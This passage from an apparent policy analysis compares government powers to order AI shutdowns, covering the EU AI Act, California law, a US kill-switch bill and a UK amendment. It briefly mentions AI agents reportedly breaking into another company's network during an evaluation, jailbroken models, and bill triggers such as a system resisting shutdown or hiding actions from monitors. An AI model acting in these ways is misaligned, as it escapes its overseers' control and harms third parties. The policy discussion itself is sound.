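| AI Kill Switch Act | All three | Bill in the US House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Evaluations and power to block models | Proposals in the US Congress |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Mainly security and reporting | Still in Parliament |
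| "Last-resort powers" amendment to that bill | Ability to stop and orders | Proposed in both Houses; the government rejected the idea |

### Duties to plan and to keep a switch

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed planning rules. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This term covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, not only deliberate misuse. A company that sells software for ranking job applications would have to consider both applicants who hide instructions in their CVs and recruiters who use the ranking for jobs it wasn't intended for.

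Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when people follow the instructions. That wording fits a faulty system better than a misused one, because someone misusing a system isn't following the instructions.

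None of these three duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

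Even then, the high-risk rules will not cover much of the misuse that operators deal with. A general chatbot with a code tool isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act, so Articles 9 and 14 would not have applied to the chatbot that helped the hospital's attacker. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

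A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting that duty. Companies that sign it always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The level resembles the triggers in an operator's risk register and has the same weakness, which is that the company sets it.

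California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents, but it doesn't require a shutdown switch. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He returned to the idea in September 2026 with an executive order that calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). An executive order mainly directs state agencies, so a lasting duty on developers to build a switch would probably need a new statute.

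### Duties to report

Reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. Signatories of the EU code send a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

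California's definition leaves out most misuse. Harm that someone causes with a model's help generally counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of a hospital's payroll, for example, would fall far below that threshold.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set stricter deadlines. Regulated organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres, managed service providers and some digital services would also have to warn customers who had probably been harmed and keep them informed as the incident developed. The duty would cover some serious breaches that hadn't yet interrupted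 any service.

It is less clear whether these duties would apply to a chatbot's developer. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's term "relevant digital service" includes large language models and chatbots. The amendment is listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which records the changes that members of the House of Lords had proposed by mid-August. If the term excludes them, a data centre might have to report an attack on its machines while the company whose model ran there had no such duty.

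Reports help other companies fix the same weakness, but most arrive too late for an emergency shutdown. A developer with 15 days to report can comply and still tell the government about an attack long after it ended. A government that wants to act within hours needs a faster way to get reports, or it has to rely on tips such as the one from Amazon in June.

### Powers that already exist

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

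The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The same article does not set this condition for a withdrawal, which only has to meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate. EU law also requires proportionality, so the courts would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, the harsher measure. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in effect unless a court suspends it.

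The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal from the EU market is better suited to a persistent problem with the model than to an attack in progress. An evaluation takes time, and the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. The withdrawal also applies only in the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model against European targets.

The US government can act much faster through export controls. In June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that led Anthropic to suspend two models within hours. The department did not have to find that anyone had been harmed, and the order had no end date. A company has little opportunity to challenge such an order, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. The company can still appeal within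 the department and argue that the order is unconstitutional.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most complete American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The congressional record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill was introduced days after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

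The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or a similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, end users' access, and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use that risked breaking the law or the company's terms, which is the part of the bill most relevant to ordinary misuse. CISA would have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an older version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections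 framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their plan in 2023.

The power to order a stop has a much narrower trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
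- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The list doesn't mention deliberate misuse. A criminal's use of a jailbroken model could still qualify under the second item, since the developer didn't intend it, but only after it caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that might cause $1 billion in damage, the government would have to wait to order a shutdown until a tenth of the damage was done.

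The fourth item might allow it to act sooner. A jailbroken model that writes ransomware is arguably pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and the definition sets no minimum harm. On that reading, the item would cover almost every successful jailbreak, including trivial ones, but if it applies only to systems that act on their own, it would cover hardly any misuse. A court would have to decide which reading is correct, possibly while a model used by millions of people was switched off.

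It is also unclear whether the bill's exception for testing would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI said happened during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has entered another company's network is no longer in one. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation qualified.

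The bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran allows a shutdown order only after an incident has happened. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have met this requirement, because nobody had publicly shown any harm from it. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) suggests a broader power to act on a danger, describing the order as available against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

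After an order, the company would preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in effect meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

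American aviation law sets the same two deadlines as Lieu's bill but gives the review to an independent agency. If the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an airline with an emergency order, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must decide within five days and can suspend the order. Under Lieu's bill, a company ordered to shut down would first have to persuade the official who issued the order, unless it went straight to court.

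A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A fine that size would ruin the smallest covered company, which has revenue of about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose more revenue each day by obeying than it would pay in fines by refusing. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel the company to comply, and the largest companies would probably take that more seriously than the fine.

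### Other American proposals

Three further proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models, mostly before release instead of during an emergency. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law.

The July text of Representative Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act* (2026) relies on licensed private organisations to assess whether a large developer's safety framework and monitoring are adequate. Trahan has since revised it, and according to Transformer the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Most of its measures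 would take 18 months to start.

Requiring approval before release avoids some of the disruption of a shutdown, because no hospital or company depends on the model yet. But it can't deal with a jailbreak that someone finds six months after launch. Evaluators already working inside the company could help then, because they would know its safeguards and could judge a report such as Amazon's within hours.

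### The British last-resort power

The British proposal began in the House of Commons, where Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Sobel, 2026, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). It would let ministers make regulations for shutting down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Its 11 sponsors included Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The amendment was not part of the bill that went to the Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar clause in August.

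Both versions set a three-part test. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something has compromised an important computer network, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI system's part may be "autonomous or non-autonomous", so the test clearly covers both people who misuse a model and a model acting alone. On this point the test is better drafted than Lieu's bill. But it applies only after a network has been compromised, so it would not cover weapons advice or fraud that involved no attack on a network.

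The clause also includes much of what an operator's own plan should contain. Data centres would need equipment to carry out an order and a secure channel for receiving it, and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The Lords version extends these duties to companies that deploy AI at large scale, and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaching them.

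Ministers would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Under Sobel's text, the company could ask the High Court to cancel the government's action or award compensation only if officials had stepped in, for example by closing a building, because they suspected an offence. A company that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which seldom leads to compensation.

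Peers renewed the call for a kill switch at the start of September, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). On 4 September ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later the government had rejected the kill switch. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

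The government has chosen to improve its ability to investigate and respond. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament about a new specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and accepted that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

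The bill is close to becoming law. On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' amendments. MPs voted down a Conservative-backed change to one of them by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026), so the government can probably get the version it wants. The Lords are due to take up the result on 7 December. Business Quarter's account of the bill in late November covers reporting and warnings to customers but does not mention a power to order a shutdown.

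### Who decides, on what evidence, for how long

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that American lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would turn off, and when that would be justified. The table compares the two existing powers and the two main proposals on similar questions.

| Power | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit | Appeal |
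|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | None | EU courts, which can suspend the decision |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | No published standard for jailbreaks | None; 18 days in June | Within the department; very limited court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident has occurred | None | The same Secretary, or a federal appeals court |
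| UK amendment | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe in a compromise and a catastrophic risk | None, but conditions for restarting | High Court for enforcement action; otherwise judicial review |

None of the four has a time limit. A government that was right to stop a model could therefore keep it off for months without justifying the decision again. The company would have to go to court and show that the order was wrong, even though the government might be keeping the evidence secret.

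The two proposals have better evidence requirements than export controls, because each sets a test that a court could apply. But neither would replace export controls. Lieu's bill leaves the Commerce Department's powers unchanged, so an official who couldn't show that a covered incident had occurred could still use those powers, with fewer checks. A new law would make shutdowns more orderly only if it also stopped officials from using older powers for the same purpose.

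### Should governments have this power?

The main argument for letting governments order a shutdown is that companies have an incentive to wait too long before stopping a model when they expect to pay for only a small part of the damage. No internal plan fully removes that incentive. A government can consider the harm to outsiders, and it may also have secret intelligence about an attack that it can't share with the company.

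Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, supports Lieu's bill. He told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This is the strongest argument for the bill's technical requirements, but it doesn't show who should decide to shut a model down. A government could require every large developer to have a tested shutdown switch and still let the company decide when to use it.

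Lieu also argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process", and the June order supports his argument. Officials who believed they faced an emergency used the law they had, which dealt with foreigners, not jailbreaks, so the shutdown was broader than the danger required. Governments will act in a serious emergency whether or not a suitable law exists, so opponents of a shutdown law have to compare it with improvised orders rather than with government inaction.

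The vagueness of the triggers for a shutdown is a serious objection, but better drafting could answer much of it. Legislators could list deliberate misuse as a trigger, specify how much harm must be likely, and require governments to use the narrowest measure that would work. Some vagueness will remain because nobody can list every future emergency.

The risk of political abuse is harder to remove through drafting. A minister who can switch off a company's main product has leverage in any other dispute with it and may never need to issue an order. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress after an order but not after a threat. It also exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but makes abuse harder to expose. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises even the British government's more modest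 clause because it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

A shutdown order can also harm people who depend on the model. Under Lieu's bill, CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on companies' switches, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The company notifies users after receiving the order, so a hospital might not learn of it until its software stopped working. The British clause is broader still, allowing the shutdown of a whole data centre. A law could draw on Feldgoise and colleagues' layers of shutdown by requiring officials to explain why stopping an account, a tool or a single model would not be enough.

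The last objection is that the power would miss the hardest cases. Lieu's bill covers companies that provide models through a hosted or similar service, so it would do little to stop a criminal running an open-weight model at home. A British order would also be limited because many of the models people use in Britain run abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports the argument that British firms would still depend on foreign technology and would need to reduce that dependence as well.

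The British government's version of this objection is sound when the attacker is overseas. If a gang abroad uses an American model against British hospitals, cutting off British users does not affect the gang and may deprive the hospitals' defenders of the same tool. The objection is weaker when the dangerous system is in Britain, for example a hijacked agent with access to a water company's controls. Stopping that agent would end the harm even if every other copy of the model kept running. The objection therefore counts against a national ban on a model in most emergencies, but not against a power to disconnect one system from an essential service.

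The American government can shut down more of the leading AI systems than other governments can, because several of the leading developers are American companies. A mistaken American order would therefore harm users all over the world, most of whom cannot vote in the United States and have no standing in its courts.

An automatic expiry would address several of these objections. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a stock without a hearing, but only for up to ten business days. A shutdown law could similarly let an official order an immediate stop on limited evidence. The order would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless an independent judge found enough evidence to extend it. The judge could examine secret intelligence in private, and the government would publish its reasons once that was safe. In June, 72 hours would have been enough for outside experts to test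 the jailbreak on harder problems than the ones in Amazon's report.
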